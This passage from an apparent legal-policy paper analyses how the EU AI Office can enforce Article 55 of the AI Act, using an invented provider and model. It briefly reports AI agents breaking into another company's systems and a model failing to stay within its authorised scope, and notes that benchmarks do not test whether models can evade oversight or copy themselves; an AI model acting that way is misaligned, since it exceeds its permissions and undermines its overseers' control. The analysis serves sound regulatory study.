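| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. A government can change the company's decision with penalties, but their effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

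Suppose Norda, the invented company from the earlier sections, finds a flaw in the filter that stops its model Heron from answering questions about dangerous viruses. Repairing the filter would cost €5 million and prevent an expected €8 million in lost business. M is €3 million, so Norda would make the repair even without any threat from a regulator.

Suppose the only adequate remedy is to delay Heron by three months, at a cost of €200 million. M is then minus €192 million. If Norda sees a 10% chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed €1.92 billion to change its decision. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so the Commission could impose one that large only if Norda's turnover were more than €64 billion. A company with lower turnover would delay Heron only if it cared about the danger for other reasons, or if it expected the Commission to restrict the model as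 well as impose a fine.

In the model, enforcing only the second step also gives a company a reason not to look for expensive problems, or to hide the ones it finds, because it has to carry out whatever its plan recommends. The Code reduces this risk by setting standards for the search and the tests, but Norda's own staff still do most of that work.

### Evidence from food and chemicals

In the late 1990s the United States began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant identifies the points in its process where it can control contamination, sets a limit for each one and records whether it stays within that limit. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth. It found significant violations in 44, and 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. Yet after the system came in, the share of meat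 samples containing Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product.

These results suggest that a plant can have poor paperwork and still become safer. But the Department combined the planning duty with limits on Salmonella and E. coli, so the improvement may have come from the limits rather than the planning. The results also cover only 47 plants, less than 1% of those the Department inspects.

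The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began requiring chemical plants to analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But the main worker-safety rule dates from 1992, so part of the fall may have come before it.

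A better test comes from state laws on toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the Massachusetts law of 1989 to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn. Campaigners seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals, so industry negotiated a planning law instead. Companies must study their use of toxic chemicals, write a plan to reduce it and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they do not have to follow it.

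Toxic chemical use in Massachusetts fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and the state credited the law with part of the drop. However, other New England states without comparable laws also cut their toxic emissions faster than the national average.

Fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, while others did not. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared the changes at plants subject to these laws with the changes at other plants. The plants with planning duties cut their toxic releases by more pounds and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. A national trend towards cleaner production would have affected both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference. This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, even if the law does not require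 them to follow their plans.

One weakness is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that filing fees and non-reporting penalties affected releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

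### How far this evidence applies to AI

Planning probably worked for toxic chemicals partly because using less of them can save money. In a survey of facilities covered by the Massachusetts law, about 80% said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state says the purpose of planning is to find options that "make economic sense" for the facility. An AI company has a similar incentive to make an inexpensive repair, but not to withdraw its best-selling model, even if it discovers that it should.

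Regulators can also measure chemical releases in pounds, but they have no comparable measure of the risk from an AI model. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a provider managed its risks well.

Researchers will also find it hard to repeat Bennear's comparison. Article 55 began to apply to all new models on the same day, and the leading companies sell much the same models around the world, so there is no obvious group of companies to which the duty does not apply. Researchers could compare signatories of the Code with Meta, which refused to sign, but the companies that signed may already have been more careful.

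The AI Office's task is easier in one respect, because it supervises only a handful of providers of models with systemic risk and could read every report they send. At the time of the American food reviews, by contrast, officials in the two largest inspection offices for meat and poultry said they might need five more years to read all the plants' plans. The Food and Drug Administration, which inspects fish processors, visited each one only once a year, and on about half of these visits the production line it had chosen was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork.

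The Office could also get involved earlier. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States does not. Coglianese and Lazer see early involvement as useful when nobody can say clearly in advance what a good plan looks like, which is true of AI. The Office would have only a few plans to review, which weakens the usual objection about the cost of reviewing thousands. But the Code does not require advance approval, and reviewing a plan is useful only if the reviewer understands it. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was any good.

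### What the providers have published

The leading AI companies publish policies on when a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The table compares the criteria that four of the Code's signatories used for biological and chemical weapons in 2025, when the Code came into use. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

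| Company | Tier | Metric | Stated margin | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | A range of tests, then a judgement | The model must be "sufficiently below" the tier; no figure | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft |
| OpenAI | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tests with indicative thresholds, then a judgement | No figure | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release |
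| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources and so adds to the severe harm expected | "Early warning" tests with alert thresholds | The alert should come before the model reaches the tier; no figure | Release only after an internal body approves a safety case |
| xAI | A limit on the system's answers, not on the model's capability | Share of restricted questions the system answers | None stated | Release if the share is below 1 in 20 |

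The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar dangers, but an outsider could not tell from them whether a particular model had reached the tier. None gives a numerical margin. The invented calculation for Heron, in which a 24-point margin put the model in a higher tier, is more specific than anything in the table.

xAI gives a number, which makes its decision easier to check. But the number measures how well the system refuses dangerous questions, not how much the model knows. A system that answered 4% of them would pass. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who asked 20 times would have a 56% chance of at least one answer. The Code also requires tiers based on capabilities for this risk, so xAI's limit would not be enough by itself.

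These policies may differ from the Frameworks that the companies give the AI Office, because a Framework can contain figures that the company keeps out of its public policy. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that giving providers so much discretion could dilute the rules. The table shows how much of that discretion the companies have used in their public policies.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a company could be more specific. Its sample tier covers chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. The framework presumes that a model has reached this tier if it performs about as well on biology tests as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent or Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to verify that attackers could not find a general way around its safeguards in thousands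 of hours of trying.

METR chose those three models because their developers had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached the companies' own biological risk tiers, and had added safeguards. This is evidence that a company's own risk tiers can lead it to change a product. But all three came out before 2 August 2025, when Article 55 began to apply. The companies may have been preparing for the law, but they were also following policies they had adopted voluntarily.

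### How outsiders grade these policies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve policies would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability at which they would pause development.

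For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025), independent experts graded the companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, had no clear lead over Meta, which did not sign it, although the index measures much more than the Code covers.

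A company's score depends on which criteria the graders chose and how they weighted them, so a score of 35% does not mean that the company controls 35% of its risks. A company that explains its methods well can also score higher than one that does the same work privately. As the American meat plants show, a plant's documents may not reflect how safe its products are. Still, the missing limits on risk are a reasonable concern, because without them a company could follow its policy perfectly and still accept almost any level of danger.

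### What the public cannot check

Outsiders cannot see whether the companies apply their criteria properly, because the safety margins and detailed reasoning are in the Model Reports, which go to the AI Office. Companies publish documents, often called system cards, about their new models. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but a summary may leave out a test result that would change a reader's mind.

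Massachusetts also keeps companies' toxic-chemical plans confidential, but researchers can still compare the plants' reported releases with those in other states. Outside researchers who have not seen an AI company's Model Report have no similar figures to compare.

Some secrecy is necessary to protect safeguards and trade secrets, but a company could, for example, publish the size of its safety margin without revealing how to make a weapon.

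### What common tests leave out

A company can also file a long report that contains little useful evidence. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code tells providers to consider. The study collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. More than half came from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and the rest came from tests of social bias, common sense, truthfulness and difficult reasoning.

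The team used language models to sort the questions by the Code's categories, and checked this method against a sample of 597 human-labelled questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. These three abilities matter most for loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

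The result depends on which benchmarks the team chose, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Exam questions are a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Developers who want to know would give the model a computer and watch what it does. The team also left out coding benchmarks and a SecureBio biology benchmark that the team's own survey says OpenAI and Anthropic use. Prandi and colleagues conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own, and the figures support that.

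The study shows how a provider could produce extensive documentation without assessing the relevant risk. Norda could report Heron's answers to nearly 200,000 questions and still have no evidence about loss of control. The Code requires tests that suit the risk, so such a report would breach Commitment 3. The AI Office would notice the breach only if its staff checked what the questions measured.

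### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can weaken its own safety limit when keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's pledge to pause development of a model if it did not have adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so Anthropic kept its documentation duties while weakening a promise about what it would do.

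A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a less careful one continues, the public may face the same danger from a worse developer. But a limit that depends on competitors no longer measures how much risk the public bears. If several companies adopted the same exception, each could cite the others as its reason to continue, even if all of them thought the risk was too high.

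Anthropic has also signed the Code, whose rule on acceptable risk makes no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. Anthropic cannot remove that rule by editing its own policy, but it could argue that a model's risk is acceptable because competitors already offer similar models. The AI Office would then have to show that this criterion was not appropriate.

### OpenAI holds back Astra

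OpenAI's conduct, by contrast, suggests that written risk rules can influence what a company does. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development at this level until it had specified suitable safeguards. The pause was broadly consistent with that rule, which was more than a year old.

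On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These limits go beyond documentation, because they withhold something that customers would pay for. But OpenAI itself decided that the limits were sufficient, and began releasing the model two days later.

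Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence that internal testing can change conduct, because OpenAI gave up a whole public release. OpenAI also seems to have gone beyond the published tiers in its framework, since these mainly measure a model's capabilities and the reported problem was the model's behaviour. It may have been especially cautious because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

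No public evidence shows that EU law influenced any of these decisions. Anthropic changed its policy before the Commission could impose fines for breaches of Article 55. OpenAI restricted Astra and shelved its successor soon after the Commission gained that power, but it may have acted to protect its reputation or to follow its own framework, which already called for safeguards. If the AI Office influenced OpenAI, the evidence is probably in confidential reports and letters.

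## What can the AI Office do when mitigation falls short?

When a provider's safeguards are too weak, the Commission can use powers it gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model, and request safeguards or a recall (Articles 88 to 94 of the Act), and it can impose fines (Article 101).

The table shows when the Commission can use each power and what penalty a provider can face for refusing to comply. Its source for Article 89 is Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, and its other sources are the European Commission's official pages for *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

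| Power | Trigger | What the provider must do | Maximum fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and complaints, Article 89 | None for monitoring; a complaint must allege an infringement | Nothing specific | None |
| Qualified alert, Article 90 | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | Nothing until the Commission uses another power | None |
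| Request for information, Article 91 | The Commission wants documents drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or needs other information to assess compliance | Supply correct and complete information by the deadline | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks | Give access to the model | The same |
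| Request for measures, Article 93 | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; mitigation has a further condition | Carry out the measure | The same |

Take Norda's model Heron again, which goes on sale in May 2027 with a filter meant to block questions about dangerous viruses. Suppose a software company in Utrecht has built a laboratory assistant on Heron. In September, the company finds that users can get round the filter by rephrasing their questions. It tells Norda, which does nothing.

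### How a case starts

Article 89 gives the Utrecht company a right to complain to the Commission because it is a downstream provider, meaning that it builds its own AI system on someone else's model. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions the company thinks Norda has infringed and explain why. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that a complaint can concern the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

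The company has to identify itself, although the Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially. The company may hesitate to complain because its product depends on Norda. If its complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them.

Other people have less direct ways to report a problem. The European Commission's general complaints form excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, according to its *AI Act complaints tool*. Norda's employees and others who work with it can report some violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. A member of the public can complain to a national authority under Article 85, but the authority can ask the Commission to act only if that is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks.

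The scientific panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, which must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may use its powers after informing the AI Board, but it does not have to. It can also act without an alert or a complaint, because the AI Office can monitor providers on its own initiative, including by checking whether signatories keep to the Code.

### Demanding information

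The Commission would probably begin by asking Norda for Heron's test records, its reports of ways to bypass the filter and any internal discussion of whether to repair it. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office can choose to open a structured dialogue with Norda before this request, and again before requesting access to the model or asking Norda to take measures.

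Norda's lawyers can answer for it, but Norda remains responsible for any mistakes. A limit from EU competition law probably applies to the questions. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company hand over existing documents, even incriminating ones, but could not make it admit an infringement. The Commission could therefore demand Norda's emails about the filter, but probably not an answer to the question "Why did you break Article 55?"

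Article 101 sets a single maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million for everything it covers, including failing to answer a request for information and refusing access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) instead gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for these two violations. Those figures appear in Article 99(5), which concerns false or incomplete information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million rather than €100 million.

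Article 101 also lacks the protection that Article 99 gives small companies, whose maximum fine under Article 99 is the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million under Article 101, although the fine would have to be proportionate.

### Testing the model

If Norda's answers do not settle whether it has complied, the AI Office can evaluate Heron after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without first requesting information. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as a sequence of escalating steps. The Office will probably use them that way, but the Act does not always require it to.

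Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for all the access that Norda's own employees have, and more, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

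The AI Office can also make Norda switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. Otherwise Norda could look up the test questions and block only those, without strengthening the filter. The decision requesting access sets the deadline and may specify how fast the model must respond, which would keep Norda from hindering the tests with a very slow connection.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A laboratory that tested Heron for Norda before release might therefore not qualify. Norda can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

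Suppose the experts answer 41% of the questions correctly with the filter on, compared with 12% for Norda's own specialists. Adding Norda's allowances of 6 points for measurement error and 8 for expected gains brings the total to 55%, which is above the 50% limit in Norda's own Framework. The Commission can then show that something is wrong without replacing Norda's view of acceptable risk with its own.

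### The gap in Article 93

Under Article 93(1), the Commission can request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- (a) measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

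Point (a) omits Article 55. Under point (a), the Commission can request that a foreign provider appoint a representative in the EU, as Article 54 requires, but not that a provider test its model properly or report a serious incident. This omission is easy to miss. Christoph, for example, writes that the AI Office can require a provider to comply with its obligations, without mentioning it.

There is good evidence that the legislature meant to treat mitigation differently. It makes sense to require the Commission to test a model before asking a company to change it, because changing a model used by millions of people may be a much greater burden than completing a form. Recital 164, which Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* lists as relevant to this part of the Act, likewise links requests for mitigation to identified systemic risks.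 Article 91, two articles earlier, names Articles 53 and 55 together, so the drafters had not overlooked Article 55.

The drafting history also makes a numbering mistake unlikely. The version that member-state representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024, reproduced in *Article 68k*, referred to obligations in "Title VIIIa, Chapter 2". That chapter contained the duties now in Articles 53 and 54, while the duties now in Article 55 were in a separate chapter. The reference therefore already omitted the Article 55 duties before the Act received its final numbering.

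It could still have been a mistake from the start. Negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023 and did further technical work on the text in January, according to the Council of the EU, so they had little time to check every cross-reference. The result is also odd for the duties in Article 55 that do not concern mitigation, since evaluating a model does not help to establish, for example, that its provider failed to report a death.

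The legislature did not use the Digital Omnibus to correct the wording, which was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that member states rewrote the rules on the AI Office's requests for information and physical inspections in some detail during those negotiations. But the lack of a correction is only weak evidence that the legislature intended the wording, since nobody may have raised Article 93.

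The most plausible explanation is that the legislature chose a stricter condition for requests to mitigate and, in doing so, overlooked the other duties in Article 55. Whatever the cause, the Commission cannot safely read Article 55 into point (a). Ignoring a request under Article 93 can lead to a fine, and courts are reluctant to extend a rule beyond its wording when breaching it carries penalties.

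The gap matters most for cybersecurity. If Norda's servers were badly protected, the Commission could not request better protection under point (a). It could treat the possible theft of Heron as a source of systemic risk and use point (b), but it would first need an evaluation. The Commission's right to request access to the hosting infrastructure would help with that evaluation.

If Norda's test records or incident reports are missing, the Commission can simply request them under Article 91, which covers Article 55, and fine Norda if it does not supply them.

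### Withdrawal and recall

Point (c) has no condition of its own. On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern to request a better filter, but can request a recall of the whole model without either. This is hard to defend, because a recall is usually the more drastic measure.

In practice, proportionality narrows the difference. If a filter would solve the problem, a recall is not "necessary". Norda could also argue that the Commission had used point (c) to avoid the evaluation that point (b) requires. That argument would be strong if the Commission told Norda to withdraw Heron until it had repaired the filter, because this would in effect be a request for mitigation.

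The literal reading is more useful in an emergency. If someone published a method for getting a complete weapon design out of Heron, the Commission could request an immediate restriction without first running weeks of tests. Point (c) also covers milder restrictions, such as limiting Heron to vetted users.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must state its exact reasons and tell Norda how it can challenge the measure. Before making the request, the Commission must also give Norda at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

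The Commission could request more mitigation under Article 93 without proving that a provider has done anything wrong, so even a careful provider could receive a request. That provider would risk a fine only if it then failed to carry out the request.

### Binding commitments

Norda may prefer to settle. If it offers to repair the filter during a structured dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make that promise binding by a formal decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a finding that it broke the law.

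Commitments could get the Commission a specific safeguard within weeks if Norda agreed, because Article 93(3) does not mention an evaluation. Norda would avoid a recall and could help choose the remedy. The risk is that the Commission accepts a vague promise, such as "Norda will improve its filter", which would be almost impossible to enforce. A commitment that "specialists will extract fewer than 15% of the answers by 1 December" would be easy to check.

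The Act is less clear about what happens if Norda breaks its commitment. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act expressly allow fines for breaching a binding commitment, but Article 101 does not. It allows a fine for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and a company that offers a commitment has not, strictly speaking, received a request. Under its procedural rules, the European Commission can reopen its proceedings if a provider does not respect its commitments or if the decision was based on misleading information. It could then fine Norda for the original infringement if it could prove one.

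The Commission could reduce this problem by requesting the same measure under Article 93(1)(b) as soon as Norda broke its commitment. That request would require an evaluation, so the Commission has a reason to finish testing Heron before it accepts any commitments.

### Fines and fault

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act, mishandled a request for information, failed to carry out a requested measure or refused access to its model. The "relevant provisions" almost certainly include Article 55. Recital 169, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to enforcing the obligations of general-purpose model providers through fines and does not exclude providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without first evaluating its model, even though it cannot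 request compliance with that article under Article 93(1)(a).

Providers of models with systemic risk could hardly claim not to know that Article 55 is one of the "relevant provisions", because it is addressed directly to them. This weakens an objection they might raise, that the phrase is too vague for a rule that carries heavy fines, especially as Article 99 lists the provisions it covers by number.

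The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, whichever of the four grounds it uses. The Court of Justice interpreted a similar requirement in data protection law in *Deutsche Wohnen* (Case C-807/21, 2023). It held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not the company knew it was breaking the law. The authority does not have to show that senior managers knew about the conduct.

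If the same test applies here, fault is easy to prove when a provider ignores a request, because the request states the deadline and the possible fine. It is harder when the Commission alleges weak mitigation directly under Article 55. Norda could say that experts disagreed about the filter and that its choice was reasonable. The Utrecht company's warning would damage that defence, because after September Norda knew how its users were getting round the filter.

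A fine does not fix the model, and the Commission seems unable to impose one that grows each day until the provider complies. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists what the Commission must consider in setting the amount, but no provision gives the Commission power to impose such a payment on these providers. The Digital Services Act does give the Commission such a power, with payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. If Norda paid its fine and still refused access to Heron, the Commission would have to start a new case.

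### The procedure for imposing a fine

The implementing regulation also governs proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission consulted on a draft in March and April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation*, 2026). The final rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

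The Commission must send Norda its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. Norda can ask for more time but must give reasons. The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting any evidence Norda attaches.

Norda can also see the Commission's evidence, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. Its staff receive the documents mentioned in those findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file if they agree not to share it with Norda. The file excludes internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel.

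The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case, but it loses the power to fine after five years. If Norda repairs the filter on 1 November 2027, the Commission has until 1 November 2032 to fine it. If the Commission sends a request for information on 1 June 2030, the five years start again and run until 1 June 2035. Further steps can extend the period, but only to 1 November 2037, ten years after the repair, plus any time the case spends in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and certain events can extend that period too.

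One rule allows interim measures before proceedings begin. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market on the basis of only a preliminary finding of an infringement. This would be the fastest way to stop a dangerous release, but its legal basis is uncertain. Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The article does not mention interim orders, and under EU law an implementing regulation can add detail to a law but not new powers.

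The Commission could reply that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it request a restriction or withdrawal, so the new rule merely adapts that power to emergencies. But a request differs from an order, and Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine. An order before a model's first release would also be harder to justify, because it is unclear whether the duty to mitigate applies that early. The Commission would have a stronger case if the provider had also failed to notify it of the model.

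### Two routes to a finding

Suppose the Commission has two complaints about Norda: it has not handed over the records of Heron's adversarial tests, and Heron's filter is too weak. The table shows the steps from each complaint to a fine, assuming the Commission asks Norda to strengthen the filter before fining the company.

| | Missing test records | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before proceedings | 1. Request the records | 1. Request information<br>2. Consult the AI Board<br>3. Require access to Heron<br>4. Test Heron<br>5. Hear Norda and request mitigation |
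| Steps in proceedings | 2. Open proceedings<br>3. Send preliminary findings and allow a reply<br>4. Adopt a decision | 6. Open proceedings<br>7. Send preliminary findings and allow a reply<br>8. Adopt a decision |
| What the Commission must prove | 1. It made a valid request for the records<br>2. Norda did not supply them in time<br>3. Norda was at least negligent | 1. The danger is a systemic risk at Union level<br>2. The tests raised a serious and substantiated concern<br>3. The requested measure was necessary and appropriate<br>4. Norda did not carry it out<br>5. Norda was at least negligent |
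| Total | 4 steps, 3 proofs | 8 steps, 5 proofs |

It is also easier for the Commission to prove that Norda did not send the records than to prove that the filter is dangerous. For the records, it can produce its request and show that the deadline passed without an answer. For the filter, it needs test results that will survive criticism from Norda's own experts, and an argument that the danger meets the Act's vague definition of systemic risk.

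The Commission could shorten the second case by fining Norda directly for breaching Article 55, skipping the evaluation and the request for mitigation. That would leave the same four steps as for the missing records. But the Commission would have to prove that the risk was systemic, that Norda did less about it than a competent provider would have done, and that Norda was at fault. Without tests of its own, it would depend on Norda's documents to prove most of this. It would also matter how closely the Commission may second-guess Norda's technical judgement.

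A request for mitigation takes longer, but it replaces an open-ended duty with a specific instruction. Once the Commission tells Norda to block a particular way around the filter by 1 December, the two sides can still argue about whether the instruction was justified, but checking whether Norda followed it is much easier.

The Commission therefore has a reason to pursue missing documents even when it is more worried about weak safeguards. The maximum fine is the same for both and the documents case is simpler, although the actual fine must reflect how serious the infringement was. The records may also help the Commission prove the harder case about safeguards. If Norda's Model Report names a condition that would undermine its justification, and its incident log shows that the condition has occurred, the Commission can use both documents to prove that Norda knew its safeguards were no longer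 good enough.

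## How far may the AI Office overrule a provider's judgement of acceptable risk?

The AI Act does not specify how far the AI Office must defer to a provider's acceptance determination. The Code introduced this concept after the Act became law, so no article mentions it. The Office therefore has to choose a standard of review, meaning how closely it checks the provider's judgement before replacing it with its own. The choice matters most when a provider tested its model properly and then accepted a risk that the Office would have refused, and it makes little difference when the provider never tested the model.

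The Office could apply any of four standards:

- Completeness: did the provider make the determination and document it?
- Soundness: do the provider's conclusions follow from adequate evidence?
- Reasonableness: could a careful provider with the same evidence have decided this way?
- Fresh judgement: does the AI Office itself find the risk acceptable?

### The four standards applied to Heron

Norda's model Heron scored 38% on its virology test, below the 50% at which Norda's risk tier starts. Suppose Norda releases Heron without a filter, but the AI Office's experts add a safety margin of 24 points, which raises the score to 62%. Whether the Office can object depends on how Norda reached its decision.

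| How Norda decides to release Heron | Completeness | Soundness | Reasonableness | Fresh judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It compares 38% with 50% and records no safety margin | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It adds 11 points to reach 49%, without evidence for the 11 points | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It puts Heron at 62%, but its Framework allows release if a competitor sells an equally capable model | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
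| It adds 11 points to reach 49%, with good evidence for each part of the margin | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

An unsupported margin is fairly easy to detect. The 11 points include 5 for capabilities that Norda's testers missed. If users of earlier models had found ways to raise the score by 10 points, Norda's own files would show that the 5-point allowance was too small, and an official could see this without knowing any virology.

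In the case of the competitor's model, by contrast, Norda's facts are correct and its conclusion follows from its Framework, but the criterion is at fault. If a careful provider believed a model was dangerous without a filter and could install one at little cost, it would not release the model without it, whatever its competitors were selling.

The hardest case is one where the 49% figure is well supported. Suppose Norda's testers repeated the users' techniques and found a remaining gap of only 4 points, and Norda has already scheduled another full test in two months. Some careful companies would release Heron on that evidence and others would wait. The Office could insist on its own figure of 62% only if it had the power to judge the risk afresh.

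Fresh judgement is not always the strictest standard. If the Office's tests showed that amateurs gained almost nothing from Heron, it would find the risk acceptable even if Norda had recorded no margin. Norda would still have broken the Code's rules for making the decision, but the Office would have no reason to restrict the model.

If the AI Office's tests show that Norda's facts are wrong, the Office can hold Norda to the risk limit it set for itself. The Office needs to make its own judgement of acceptable risk only when it accepts Norda's facts and still considers the risk too great.

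### What the wording of the Act supports

Article 55(2) requires a provider that has not signed the Code to show adequate means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission". The Commission would have little to assess if it could only check that the provider's file was complete. The best textual argument for limiting it to that check is that Article 55 requires the provider, not the Commission, to assess systemic risk, and does not require anyone to approve the result. This means the provider judges the risk first, but it leaves open whether the provider's judgement is final.

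Article 52 offers a more specific clue. A provider that argues its model presents no systemic risk despite passing the compute threshold must give arguments that are "sufficiently substantiated", which is a test of their soundness. If Norda claimed that Heron had no knowledge of biology, it would need to support the claim with training records and test results, not just a signed statement from its chief scientist.

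It would be odd if the Commission could examine Norda's evidence on whether Heron poses a systemic risk but had to rely on Norda's judgement of whether that risk was acceptable. But the comparison with Article 52 has limits. Under that article, the provider asks for an exception to a presumption, and someone who asks for an exception normally has to justify it. Article 55 contains no presumption that a model is too dangerous. The consequences also differ, because a provider that loses under Article 52 must carry out extra duties, while one that loses under Article 93 may have to withdraw its product. Article 52 is therefore good evidence that the legislature expected the Commission to weigh technical arguments on their merits, but weak evidence that a provider must prove its risks acceptable.

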